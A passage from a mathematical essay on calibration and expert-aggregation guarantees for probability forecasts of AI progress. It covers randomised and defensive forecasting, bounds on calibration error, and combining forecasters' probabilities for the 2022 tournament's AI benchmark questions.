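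Belot also asked how common the bad sequences are. Suppose two players build an infinite sequence of outcomes by taking turns, each adding as many outcomes as they like. Whatever the first player adds, the second can follow the adversary's rule until the forecasts on one side of 50% are wrong by at least 0.25 on average. The second player can do this on every turn, so the forecaster never settles into calibration. In topology, a set of sequences that the second player can always avoid counts as negligibly small, so by this standard the sequences on which the forecaster becomes calibrated are rare. By a Bayesian forecaster's own probabilities, that same set has probability 1. Neither measure shows how likely AI progress is to produce a bad sequence, but a guarantee that covers every sequence must also cover the bad ones.

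### Drawing the forecast at random

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game against nature and show that a forecaster who randomises can bring her forecasts as close as she likes to the observed frequencies. She loses the game if she may not randomise. Many journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the first version.

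A randomising forecaster uses her record to choose a set of possible forecasts and the probability of announcing each one. In one round, she might choose a forecast of 45% with probability one quarter and a forecast of 55% with probability three quarters. She then draws one of the two with those probabilities and announces it.

The guarantee requires that the adversary not see the current forecast before he picks the outcome. He can work out from her method and the record that this round's chances are one quarter and three quarters, but he must not know which number she has drawn. If he knew, he could apply the one-half rule to that number, and her calibration error would again be at least $T/2$. Belot points out that randomising alone does not help against an opponent who responds to the announced forecast.

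A forecast of December's best benchmark score may be public for months before the score is known. The timing assumption still holds as long as the draw does not affect the score. If the score would have been the same whether the forecaster had drawn 45% or 55%, it is as though the adversary had chosen the score without seeing the draw. The assumption fails when a forecast influences the event it predicts.

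The guarantee also applies to the expected calibration error, which is the average over the forecaster's random draws. No sequence of outcomes can make this average large, but the error in a particular run can be large if the draws are unlucky.

### A proof by minimax

Sergiu Hart thought of a short proof in 1995, during a lecture by Foster. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) writes it out in full and derives a specific number of rounds from it. The proof begins with a much easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy.

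The strategy may involve chance, so she does not know what the outcome will be, but she can calculate the probability $q_t$ that the event will happen, given everything so far. Chance errors average out only if she uses the same numbers repeatedly, so she divides the range from 0 to 1 into $N$ equal intervals and announces the midpoint of the interval that contains $q_t$, rather than $q_t$ itself. With ten intervals, her possible forecasts are 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%.

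Rounding is one of two sources of her calibration error. Each forecast is within $1/(2N)$ of the true chance, so rounding contributes at most $T/(2N)$ over $T$ rounds.

The other is luck. Consider the $n$ rounds in which she announced one particular midpoint. In each of them, the difference between the outcome and its chance, $y_t - q_t$, has mean zero and a variance of at most $1/4$. The differences are uncorrelated, because $q_t$ already takes the whole history into account. Their sum therefore has a variance of at most $n/4$ and an expected size of at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{n}$. Adding up over all $N$ midpoints gives the largest total when she uses each one equally often, $T/N$ times, and that total is $N \times \tfrac12\sqrt{T/N} = \tfrac12\sqrt{NT}$. (Hart allows for the fact that the number of uses is itself random, which does not change the answer.) Altogether,

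$$\text{expected calibration error} \;\le\; \frac{T}{2N} + \frac{\sqrt{NT}}{2}.$$

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer rounds at each midpoint, so the effects of chance average out less. The bounds for 1,000 rounds are as follows.

| Midpoints ($N$) | Rounding | Luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 22 | 272 |
| 5 | 100 | 35 | 135 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 25 | 71 | 96 |
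| 50 | 10 | 112 | 122 |

Setting $N = T^{1/3}$ makes each of the two parts $\tfrac12 T^{2/3}$, for a total of $T^{2/3}$. A slightly finer grid lowers the bound slightly but doesn't change its growth rate.

The argument so far assumes the forecaster has information that no real forecaster has. Hart removes this assumption with the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In matching pennies, one player wins if both coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If the first player knows how often her opponent shows heads, she can win at least half the time by always showing the side he favours. If she knows nothing about him, she can still win half the time by tossing her coin. The theorem extends this to every two-player game with a finite number of strategies. If a player who knew her opponent's strategy could always achieve some expected result, then there is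 a randomised strategy that achieves it against every opponent.

This is surprising because the same reasoning is usually a fallacy. As Hart observes, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The step is valid here because the players may randomise and the game is finite, with a fixed number of rounds and a fixed grid of forecasts. A forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy can keep her expected calibration error to about $T^{2/3}$, whatever that strategy is. By the minimax theorem, some randomised method achieves this against every strategy without knowing which one the adversary is using. The informed forecaster does not need to randomise because she only rounds a chance she already knows, but a single method that has to work against every adversary needs randomness.

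The proof shows that such a method exists but not how to find it, and searching for it directly is infeasible. In their later survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) count the forecaster's deterministic strategies, each of which specifies a forecast after every possible history of outcomes. With 11 possible forecasts and only ten rounds, there are $11^{1023}$ strategies, a number with 1,066 digits.

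### An explicit method

A usable method comes from David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on repeated games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers. The theorem gives the conditions under which a player can steer the average of these lists towards a target set whatever the opponent does, which is called approachability. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, applies the theorem by recording, for each midpoint, how far the observed frequency lies above or below its interval. The target is for all these distances to be zero.

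If the forecaster has never used some midpoint, or if its observed frequency lies within its own interval, she announces it. Otherwise, every midpoint has had either too many events or too few. The lowest cannot have had too few, because a frequency cannot fall below zero, and the highest cannot have had too many, because a frequency cannot exceed one. So there must be two neighbouring midpoints where the lower has had too many events and the higher too few. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their errors.

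Suppose that events have followed forecasts of 45% three more times than the interval allows, and forecasts of 55% one time too few. She then forecasts 45% with probability one quarter and 55% with probability three quarters. If the event happens, a forecast of 45% adds half an event to the larger error, while a forecast of 55% takes half an event off the smaller one. If it does not happen, the effects are reversed. With these probabilities, the expected sum of the squared errors stays the same, to a first approximation, whether or not the event happens ($\tfrac14 \times 3 = \tfrac34 \times 1$), so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other.

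The expected sum of squares then increases by at most 1 per round. After $T$ rounds, it is at most about $T$, so the errors at the $N$ midpoints add up to at most about $\sqrt{NT}$. The width of the intervals adds about $T/N$. This is the same trade-off as in Hart's proof, and it gives the same result of $T^{2/3}$.

Foster notes that the randomness hides only the last digit of the forecast, because the two candidates are always neighbours. A reader who sees 55% instead of 45% has lost little. The procedure uses only its own record, so someone who knew nothing about AI could run it and be calibrated in the long run. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, later proved that any approachability method can be efficiently converted into a no-regret method, and vice versa. They used this result to build an efficient calibrated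 forecaster.

### How fast the error can shrink

No method can keep ordinary calibration error much below $\sqrt{T}$, even when the outcomes are independent tosses of a fair coin, as Ji and Gu (2026) recall in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*. A forecaster who knows the coin is fair and says 50% every time will typically be wrong about the number of heads by around $0.4\sqrt{T}$. For many years, researchers knew only that the best possible rate lay between $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{2/3}$.

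The upper limit is hard to lower because a forecaster who only rounds the true chance cannot improve on $T^{2/3}$. Hart shows this with an adversary who spreads the chances evenly between 0 and 1, so that random error builds up at every midpoint. To do better, even a forecaster who knows the true chance must sometimes state a different number. Suppose too few events have followed her forecasts of 40%, and the chance in this round is 60%. If she says 40% again, the event will probably happen and make up some of the shortfall. Dagan and colleagues, in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, describe this as covering up past errors. It improves her calibration but worsens her expected Brier score for that round by 0.04.

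How much she can gain this way depends on a simple two-player game. It starts with a row of empty cells, which represent ranges of probability from low to high. In each round, one player, the pointer, chooses an empty cell, just as the adversary chooses the chance of the event. The other player, the labeler, puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus means that too many events followed forecasts in that range, and a minus means that too few did. Before placing the new sign, the labeler may erase any minus to the left of the chosen cell and any plus to its right, because these are the errors that the forecaster could offset given the new chance. The pointer wants as many signs as possible to survive to the end, and the labeler wants as few as possible.

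Qiao and Valiant introduced the original version, called sign preservation, in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020). A good strategy for the pointer can be converted into an adversary against the forecaster, and they used one such adversary to prove that no forecaster can guarantee a calibration error that grows more slowly than about $T^{0.528}$. Their version let the pointer use each cell only once. Dagan and colleagues let it reuse emptied cells, and showed that a good strategy for the labeler can then be converted into a forecasting method. If the labeler can keep the number of surviving signs to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ on a board of $n$ cells after $n$ rounds, some forecaster has expected calibration error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$.

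They found such a strategy for some positive $\varepsilon$, the first improvement on $T^{2/3}$ in more than two decades. They also raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$. Their adversary is oblivious to the forecasts, so this limit applies even to benchmark results that forecasts don't influence.

Two papers from 2026 fill gaps in this result. The first proof did not give a value for the improved exponent. In October, Dai and Fishelson found an explicit value, 0.662942, using a simpler strategy for the labeler. The original proof also relied on the minimax theorem, so it gave no practical algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) provides one. At each round, Zhang's forecaster substitutes an estimate for the unknown chance and controls the resulting error with a correction based on Blackwell's theorem. The computing time grows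 slightly faster than $T^{7/2}$. For 1,000 questions that is a few hundred billion steps, ignoring constants, which an ordinary computer can handle.

The improvement is negligible for forecasters. Again ignoring constants, lowering the exponent from 0.6667 to 0.6629 reduces the error by less than 3% after 1,000 rounds, and would halve it only after about $10^{81}$ rounds. The result matters because it shows that $T^{2/3}$ is not a natural limit. The true exponent could be anywhere from 0.544 to 0.663.

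Stricter definitions of calibration can restore the old limit. A user of AI forecasts might want them to be calibrated separately on different groups of questions, such as mathematics and programming, which is called multicalibration. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no forecaster can then guarantee an error that grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Three groups are enough for the proof if membership of a group may depend on the forecast as well as the question, but if it depends only on the question, the proof needs a number of groups that grows slowly with $T$.

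### From rates to numbers of questions

A total error of $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds averages $T^{-1/3}$ per question. The table compares this with $T^{-0.456}$, the average implied by the best lower bound. Both columns ignore constants.

| Questions | Average error at the $T^{2/3}$ rate | Average error at the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 38 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
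| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The middle column is close to a real guarantee, because the constant in Hart's proof is about 1. For 38 questions, the best grid gives a bound of 0.28. The right-hand column shows only how the limit scales, because the constant in the lower bound may be much smaller than 1.

The 2022 tournament's record has 38 resolved questions. Over that many questions, the best-known methods guarantee an average calibration error of at most about 0.3, compared with at most 0.5 for a forecaster who always says 50%. A forecaster would have an average error of 0.3 if she gave every event a 20% chance and half of them happened. The guarantee therefore allows underestimates of AI progress about as serious as many of those on record. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.05 would take about 8,000 questions, or one a day for 22 years.

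## What is gained by relaxing the definition of calibration?

Guarantees for ordinary calibration error require so many questions partly because that measure treats 50% and 50.01% as unrelated forecasts. If a forecaster says 50% on each of 1,000 questions and half resolve "yes", her calibration error is zero. If she instead says 50.0001%, 50.0002% and so on, never repeating a number, each forecast is its own group with an error of about half an event, and her calibration error is about 500. Nobody using the forecasts would notice the difference. Gopalan and Hu argue that a good measure should not change sharply when a forecast moves from 60% to 59.999%.

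Under calibration measures that treat nearly equal forecasts as nearly the same, a forecaster can guarantee that calibration error shrinks faster, and no longer needs to randomise. However, these measures give weaker guarantees to people who act when a forecast crosses a threshold.

### Smooth calibration error and calibration distance

Imagine a critic who multiplies each error, $y_t - p_t$, by a weight between $-1$ and 1 that depends only on the forecast, and then adds up the results. To make the total as large as possible, he gives a weight of 1 to forecasts that too many events followed and $-1$ to forecasts that too few followed. The total is then the ordinary calibration error. Smooth calibration error restricts the critic to weights that change gradually, so that forecasts one percentage point apart have weights that differ by at most 0.01:

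$$\text{smooth calibration error} = \max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)(y_t - p_t), \qquad |f(p) - f(q)| \le |p - q|.$$

With this restriction, a surplus of events at 49.9% can offset a shortfall at 50.1%, but not one at 90%.

Calibration distance is easier to picture. It is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make the record perfectly calibrated:

$$\text{calibration distance} = \min_{q} \sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t - q_t|,$$

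where $q$ ranges over all lists of forecasts with zero calibration error on the same outcomes. For the forecaster who never repeats a number, the distance is at most the sum of her tiny departures from 50%. Błasiok and colleagues proposed distance as the standard for judging other measures in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). It is never more than the ordinary calibration error and never less than half the smooth calibration error.

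These measures assign much smaller errors to a forecaster facing the previous section's adversary, who makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Over ten rounds, the forecaster who stated the frequency of events so far had an ordinary calibration error of 5.9. Her smooth calibration error was only 1.2, because most of her forecasts were between 33% and 50% and their errors largely cancelled.

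The relaxed measures are no more lenient when a forecaster's errors all go in the same direction. The critic can give every forecast a weight of 1, so the smooth error is at least the difference between the number of events and the sum of the forecasts. In the first section's example, the forecaster expected five benchmark records to fall and seven fell, so all three measures give her an error of 2. This matters for AI forecasts because most of their recorded errors are underestimates.

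### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced a simple method called defensive forecasting in 2005. Perdomo and Recht describe a version that keeps the smooth calibration error low. Before each round, the forecaster computes a function of every forecast $p$ she might make:

$$S_t(p) = \sum_{s<t} k(p, p_s)(y_s - p_s).$$

This is a weighted sum of her past errors, in which $k$ gives more weight to errors on forecasts similar to $p$. One suitable choice is

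$$k(p,p') = \tfrac12\min(p,p')^2 + \tfrac12\min(1-p,1-p')^2 + \tfrac56,$$

which ranges from 0.83, for forecasts of 0% and 100%, to 1.33, for two forecasts of 0% or two of 100%. If $S_t(p)$ is positive, too many events have followed forecasts like $p$, and if it is negative, too few have.

She then says 100% if $S_t(1)$ is zero or more. Otherwise, she says 0% if $S_t(0)$ is zero or less. If neither holds, $S_t$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it crosses zero between them, and she says the probability where it crosses. A computer can find the crossing by repeatedly halving the interval.

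The table shows five rounds against the same adversary, who now waits for the announced forecast before choosing the outcome.

| Round | $S_t(0)$ | $S_t(1)$ | Forecast | Event? | Error $y_t-p_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | no | −1 |
| 2 | −0.83 | −1.33 | 0% | yes | +1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 50% | no | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.98 | 2% | yes | +0.98 |
| 5 | 1.31 | −0.16 | 84% | no | −0.84 |

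In round 3, the two earlier errors combine to give $S_3(p) = \tfrac12 - p$, which is zero at 50%. After five rounds, the ordinary calibration error is 4.3, and the adversary can add at least half an event to it in each later round. The smooth calibration error is 1.9, and the adversary cannot make it grow faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

To see why, let $V_t$ be the sum of $k(p_r,p_s)(y_r-p_r)(y_s-p_s)$ over all pairs of rounds up to $t$, including each round paired with itself. It measures the accumulated error, squared. Each new round changes it as follows:

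$$V_t = V_{t-1} + 2(y_t-p_t)\,S_t(p_t) + k(p_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)^2.$$

The middle part, called the cross term, is never positive. If the forecast is 100%, then $S_t(p_t)$ is at least zero and the error is at most zero. If the forecast is 0%, the signs are reversed. Otherwise, $S_t(p_t)$ is zero. The last term is at most $4/3$, so $V_T$ is at most $\tfrac43 T$. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows that the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{2V_T}$, and therefore at most $\sqrt{8T/3}$, or about $1.63\sqrt{T}$. (Perdomo and Recht print $\sqrt{2T}$, which leaves out the factor of $4/3$.)

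This argument does not depend on how the outcome arises. The cross term is harmless for both possible outcomes, so the bound holds even if the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. The forecaster therefore does not need a hidden random draw. The bound also holds if the forecast influences the outcome, though it may not be useful in that case.

The relaxed definition is needed only at the step where the function $S_t$ has to cross zero. Under ordinary calibration, $k$ is 1 for identical forecasts and 0 for all others, so $S_t$ is discontinuous and can jump from positive to negative without being zero anywhere. Foster's method handles such a jump by choosing at random between two neighbouring forecasts. A defensive forecaster who wants ordinary calibration can do something similar. Perdomo and Recht have her round each forecast at random to a grid, so that 89% becomes 90%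 four times in five and 85% otherwise. Her ordinary calibration error then grows at the old rate of $T^{2/3}$.

### How many questions the new guarantees need

A different method gives an equally simple bound on calibration distance. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) starts with an imaginary forecaster who can see each outcome before she settles on a forecast. Her possible forecasts are $0, 1/m, 2/m, \ldots, 1$. In each round, she finds two neighbouring values where events have happened at least as often as forecast at the lower value and no more often than forecast at the higher one. She announces the higher value if the event happens and the lower one if it does not. Each new error then has the opposite sign to any error already accumulated at that value, so the total at any value never exceeds one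 event. There are $m+1$ values, so her calibration error is at most $m+1$.

A real forecaster cannot see the outcome before forecasting, but she can work out the same two values and announce either one. Her forecast is then within $1/m$ of the imaginary forecaster's in every round, so their forecasts differ by at most $T/m$ in total. After seeing the outcome, she updates the imaginary forecaster's record rather than her own. Her calibration distance is therefore at most $T/m + m + 1$, which is about $2\sqrt{T}+1$ when $m$ is close to $\sqrt{T}$. Like defensive forecasting, the method is deterministic.

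The table compares the resulting average per question with the bound on ordinary calibration error from Hart's proof, using the best grid for each number of questions.

| Questions | Ordinary calibration error | Calibration distance |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Calibration distance never exceeds ordinary calibration error, so Hart's bound applies to both. It is smaller than the newer bound up to about 120 questions, so it gives the better guarantee for the 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament. For longer records the newer bound is better, and it guarantees an average calibration distance of 0.05 after about 1,640 questions instead of 8,000. At one question a day, that is four and a half years instead of 22.

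The rate of $\sqrt{T}$ cannot be improved, although this is harder to prove than it looks. Fair coin tosses force ordinary calibration error to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, but they don't do the same for smooth calibration error. In *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024), Qiao and Zheng showed that a forecaster can make her smooth calibration error on coin tosses grow only like a power of $\log T$. Suppose she says 50% for the first 5,000 of 10,000 tosses and sees 35 more heads than expected. She then says 53% until the sum of her forecasts matches the number of heads, which takes about 1,200 tosses, and starts again with the tosses that remain. Forecasts of 50% and 53% are close enough for the errors to offset each other. With a cleverer adversary, Qiao and Zheng could prove only that the error must grow at least as fast as $T^{1/3}$.

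Ji and Gu closed the gap in November 2026, with proof ideas partly developed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their adversary makes this kind of catching up expensive. He keeps track of the surplus, which is the number of events so far minus the sum of the forecasts, and sets the chance of the next event to

$$\frac12 + \frac{\text{surplus}}{4r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{3}.$$

Over 400 rounds, for instance, a surplus of four events raises the chance of an event to 65%. To reduce the surplus, the forecaster must now say more than 65%, whereas before, slightly more than 50% was enough. To reduce a deficit, she must forecast below a chance that is already low. Her high forecasts are then too high and her low forecasts too low, and these errors cannot offset each other because the forecasts are far apart. If she avoids this by letting the surplus or deficit reach $r$, the adversary repeats the same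 outcome in every remaining round, and she can never reduce that surplus or deficit.

Either way, the forecaster's expected smooth calibration error is at least $0.058\sqrt{T}$, and her expected calibration distance is at least half that. The bound also applies to forecasters who randomise and to outcomes fixed in advance. The constants could be much better, since the guarantee of $2\sqrt{T}+1$ is about 70 times the lower bound for calibration distance.

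### What a person acting on the forecasts needs

A security team cares whether following the forecasts will leave it better off, not about calibration distance as such. Suppose it loses 0.1 by preparing in vain and 0.9 by being caught unprepared, so it should prepare whenever the chance of a new AI capability is at least 10%. In an example adapted from *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), 50 out of 100 possible capabilities appear. The forecaster says either 0% or 100% each time and is right about 40 of the 50 that appear and 40 of the 50 that do not. Her total Brier score is 20, which is better than the 25 she would get by saying 50% every time. But a team that follows her is caught unprepared ten times and prepares in vain ten times, for a total loss of 10. If it had relied on the constant 50%, it would have prepared every time and lost 5.

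U-calibration error is designed to detect such cases. It is the forecaster's largest regret under any proper loss $\ell$ with values between $-1$ and 1, compared with always stating the base rate $\beta$:

$$\max_{\ell}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell(p_t,y_t) - \ell(\beta,y_t)\big].$$

Anyone with bounded stakes who takes the forecasts at face value is in effect applying one of these losses. If the U-calibration error is small, none of these people would have done much better by using the base rate instead. There is no need to check every loss, because Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the largest regret among users with a single threshold is at least half the U-calibration error.

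Low ordinary calibration error guarantees low U-calibration error, but is not necessary for it. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method whose expected U-calibration error grows only like $\sqrt{T}$. The method draws each forecast at random from a distribution centred near the frequency of events so far, and narrows the distribution as more questions resolve. In a run of 400 questions, if 60% of the first 100 resolved "yes", the next forecast has about a 27% chance of being below 50%.

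Randomness is unavoidable here. A team that prepares whenever the forecast is at least 50% is wrong every time against the adversary in the table of five rounds, and that adversary can defeat any deterministic method in the same way. Defensive forecasting keeps the smooth calibration error low even against this adversary, so a low smooth error does not protect people who act on a threshold.

*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a good forecaster and a bad one have the same small smooth calibration error, 0.01 per question. The example has two equally common kinds of case, one where the event always happens and one where it never does. The good forecaster says 51% for the first kind and 49% for the second, while the bad one says the reverse. Someone who acts only when the forecast is above 50% is therefore always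 right with the good forecaster and always wrong with the bad one.

A user can add random noise to each forecast before acting on it. If the noise is uniform on $\pm\sigma$ and the average smooth calibration error is $e$, the user's average loss from taking the noisy forecasts at face value, instead of reinterpreting them in the best possible way, is of order $\sigma + e/\sigma$. This is of order $\sqrt{e}$ when $\sigma = \sqrt{e}$. After 10,000 questions, defensive forecasting guarantees an $e$ of at most 0.016, so the loss is around 0.13 per question, ignoring constants. Adding noise also means that the outcome must once again not depend on a random draw. And it hurts anyone with a good forecaster, because noise much larger than one percentage point makes 51% and 49% almost indistinguishable, so the user is right only about half the time.

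A forecaster who knows how people will use her forecasts can aim for a more specific form of calibration. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers people who know only that the forecasts pass certain calibration tests and want to do as well as possible in the worst case consistent with those tests. If the tests include the ones for their own decisions, their best policy is to trust the forecasts. For the security team, that means checking calibration separately for forecasts above and below 10%.

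U-calibration is also a weak guarantee when the pace of AI progress changes, because it compares the forecaster only with a single constant forecast. Suppose 100 attempts in a row to break a benchmark record succeed and the next 100 all fail. A forecaster who always predicts the frequency so far gives forecasts at or near 100% until the change, then lowers them slowly towards 50%. In the second half she predicts about 70 events in total and none happen. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in a long sequence of this kind her average U-calibration error still tends to zero, since always forecasting the base rate of 50% would serve every user as badly as her forecasts do. Smooth calibration error does detect the failure, because her errors in the second half all have the same sign.

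A user's swap regret is how much she could gain by relabeling the forecasts she receives, for instance by reading everything between 50% and 99% as 0%. This gain can be large. Only ordinary calibration protects every user against swap regret, which under the Brier score equals the squared calibration error. Kleinberg and colleagues doubt that this protection matters much for events such as the weather, where nobody is trying to exploit the user. Ordinary calibration error is also hard to estimate from a limited sample of forecasts. Smooth calibration error is easy to estimate, but it does not limit the harm to every user. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) develops measures intended to be easy to estimate while still protecting every user.

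### Calibration without foresight

The defensive forecaster in the table said 2% in round 4 and 84% in round 5. In between, she had learned only that one more event had happened. She chose each number to limit her accumulated error whatever happened next. Perdomo and Recht call this bookkeeping. Like Foster's method, it works for someone who knows nothing about AI, so a good calibration record is poor evidence that a forecaster understands the subject.

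The method can use facts about each question, such as the current best score or the time left until the deadline, if someone supplies them. Perdomo and Recht do this by adding terms to $k$ that depend on those facts. The forecasts remain smoothly calibrated, and their total Brier score stays within order $\sqrt{T}$ of the score of the best linear formula that uses the same facts and has coefficients within a fixed size limit. If no such formula predicts AI progress well, the guarantee still holds, but the forecasts may be just as poor.

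## What does a no-regret guarantee promise when forecasts are combined?

Someone who knows little about AI can still forecast it well by relying on better-informed sources, provided she can find out which ones to trust. In prediction with expert advice, $N$ sources each give a probability in every round, the forecaster combines them into one probability, and then everyone sees the outcome. The sources may be people, crowds, AI systems or simple formulas, and all are called experts regardless of their expertise. The forecaster's regret measures how much worse her forecasts are than those of the best single source.

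Under the Brier score and the log loss, she can keep this regret below a small fixed number, whatever the outcomes are and however many questions she answers. This guarantee is much stronger than any available for calibration error, but it is only relative, so she may forecast badly if all the sources do.

### Weighting sources by their record

For the log loss, the method is Bayesian updating. The forecaster first gives each of the $N$ sources a weight of $1/N$. After each round, she multiplies each weight by the probability that the source gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Her forecast is the weighted average of the sources' forecasts.

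Let $P_i$ be the product of the probabilities that source $i$ gave to the actual outcomes over all $T$ rounds, and let $P$ be the same product for the forecaster. Then, for every source $i$,

$$\begin{aligned} P &= \frac{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_N}{N} \\ &\ge \frac{P_i}{N}, \\ -\ln P &\le -\ln P_i + \ln N. \end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the weights are proportional to the sources' products so far. The probability she gives to each outcome is therefore the new sum of the products divided by the old sum. When we multiply these ratios, everything cancels except the final sum and the starting sum, which is $N$. The second line drops all the terms but one, and the third takes logarithms. Since $-\ln P$ is her total log loss, her regret is at most $\ln N$.

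The forecaster does not have to start with equal weights. If a source starts with weight $w$, her regret against it is at most $\ln(1/w)$, so she can give an implausible source a low weight without falling far behind it if it turns out to be right.

### The Brier score

Vladimir Vovk's aggregating algorithm, which dates from 1990, extends this argument to the Brier score. After each round, the forecaster multiplies source $i$'s weight by $e^{-2(p_{i,t}-y_t)^2}$, where $p_{i,t}$ is its forecast. A source that was certain and right keeps its whole weight, while one that was certain and wrong keeps 14% of it, before rescaling. These factors take the place of the probabilities in the proof, which still works if the forecaster can find a probability $p_t$ such that, for both possible outcomes $y$,

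$$e^{-2(p_t-y)^2} \;\ge\; \sum_{i} w_{i,t}\, e^{-2(p_{i,t}-y)^2}.$$

The same cancellation then gives $e^{-2L} \ge e^{-2L_i}/N$, where $L$ and $L_i$ are the total Brier scores of the forecaster and source $i$. Taking logarithms and dividing by 2 shows that her regret is at most $\tfrac12\ln N$.

A suitable $p_t$ always exists. V'yugin and Trunov (2021), in *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, give a formula for it, which at this learning rate is

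$$p_t = \frac12 + \frac14 \ln \frac{\sum_i w_{i,t}\, e^{-2(1-p_{i,t})^2}}{\sum_i w_{i,t}\, e^{-2p_{i,t}^2}}.$$

The formula usually gives a result close to the weighted average. For equally weighted forecasts of 9.3% and 21.4%, the formula gives 15.9% and the average is 15.4%.

A forecaster who prefers a plain weighted average has to adjust the weights more slowly. The proof of her bound requires $e^{-\eta(p-y)^2}$ to be concave in $p$, so that its value at the average forecast is at least the average of its values at the individual forecasts. This holds for all forecasts only if the rate $\eta$ is at most $\tfrac12$, a quarter of the aggregating algorithm's rate, which makes her bound four times as large, at $2\ln N$. Under the log loss, the plain average already gives the best bound. The table shows the most that each method can lose to the best source in total, over any number of questions.

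| Sources | Log loss, weighted average | Brier score, aggregating algorithm | Brier score, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 9.21 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.45 | 13.82 |

Vovk and Zhdanov (2007) prove in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* that no method can guarantee a smaller gap in total loss to the best forecaster than the aggregating algorithm does. Their bound on this gap is $\ln N$ because they count the squared error on both outcomes, as Brier did. They also tested the algorithm on bookmakers' odds for 6,473 English football matches and 10,087 tennis matches. Its total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker throughout, although some of the bookmakers were poor. On the tennis data, the weighted average fell about twice as far behind the best bookmaker as the aggregating algorithm did.

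These bounds do not grow with $T$ because, under the Brier score and the log loss, a forecaster gains by averaging sources that disagree. Suppose one source says 100% before each of 100 fair coin tosses and another says 0%. The luckier source will be wrong about 46 times. If the score is the absolute difference between probability and outcome, the forecaster expects to lose 50 whatever she forecasts, so her regret is about 4, and it grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Under the Brier score, she can say 50% every time and lose only 25, while the luckier source loses about 46. When the sources agree, her regret is small whichever one she follows. The remaining regret is a one-time loss from finding out which source is best.

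Losses that allow this argument are called mixable. Vovk also proved that no other loss allows a bound independent of $T$, according to *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014). For bounded losses in general, the worst-case regret of the standard method grows like $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, as Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026) note in *From Many Models, One*. They obtain bounds that do not grow with $T$ by assuming that each source's expected loss stays the same over time and that one source is clearly the best, but neither assumption is safe for forecasts of AI progress.

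The guarantee becomes useful after few questions. A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 on every question, so her regret against any source is at most 0.25 per question. The aggregating algorithm has a lower bound on regret than this once there are more than $2\ln N$ questions, so 10 questions are enough for a pool of 100 sources. If all 169 participants in the 2022 tournament had answered all 38 resolved questions, the algorithm would have guaranteed an average Brier score at most 0.07 worse than the best participant's.

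The guarantee also extends to other scoring rules. Chernov and Vovk (2009) show in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* that a single sequence of forecasts can have a regret of at most $\ln N + 0.7$ under the log loss and $\tfrac12\ln N + 0.4$ under the Brier score, so the forecaster does not have to choose between them. V'yugin and Trunov cover sources that give a whole distribution over a numerical result, such as a benchmark score. They use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every threshold the result might pass. For results between 0 and 1, the regret is at most $\tfrac12\ln N$.

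### Four results from the 2022 tournament

Suppose a forecaster had used Bayesian updating, with equal starting weights, to combine the superforecasters' and domain experts' probabilities for the four AI results from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Combined forecast | Log loss | Domain experts' weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
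| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% | 1.87 | 69.7% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 19.6% | 1.63 | 88.9% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 40.9% | 0.89 | 94.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 2.49 | 98.5% |

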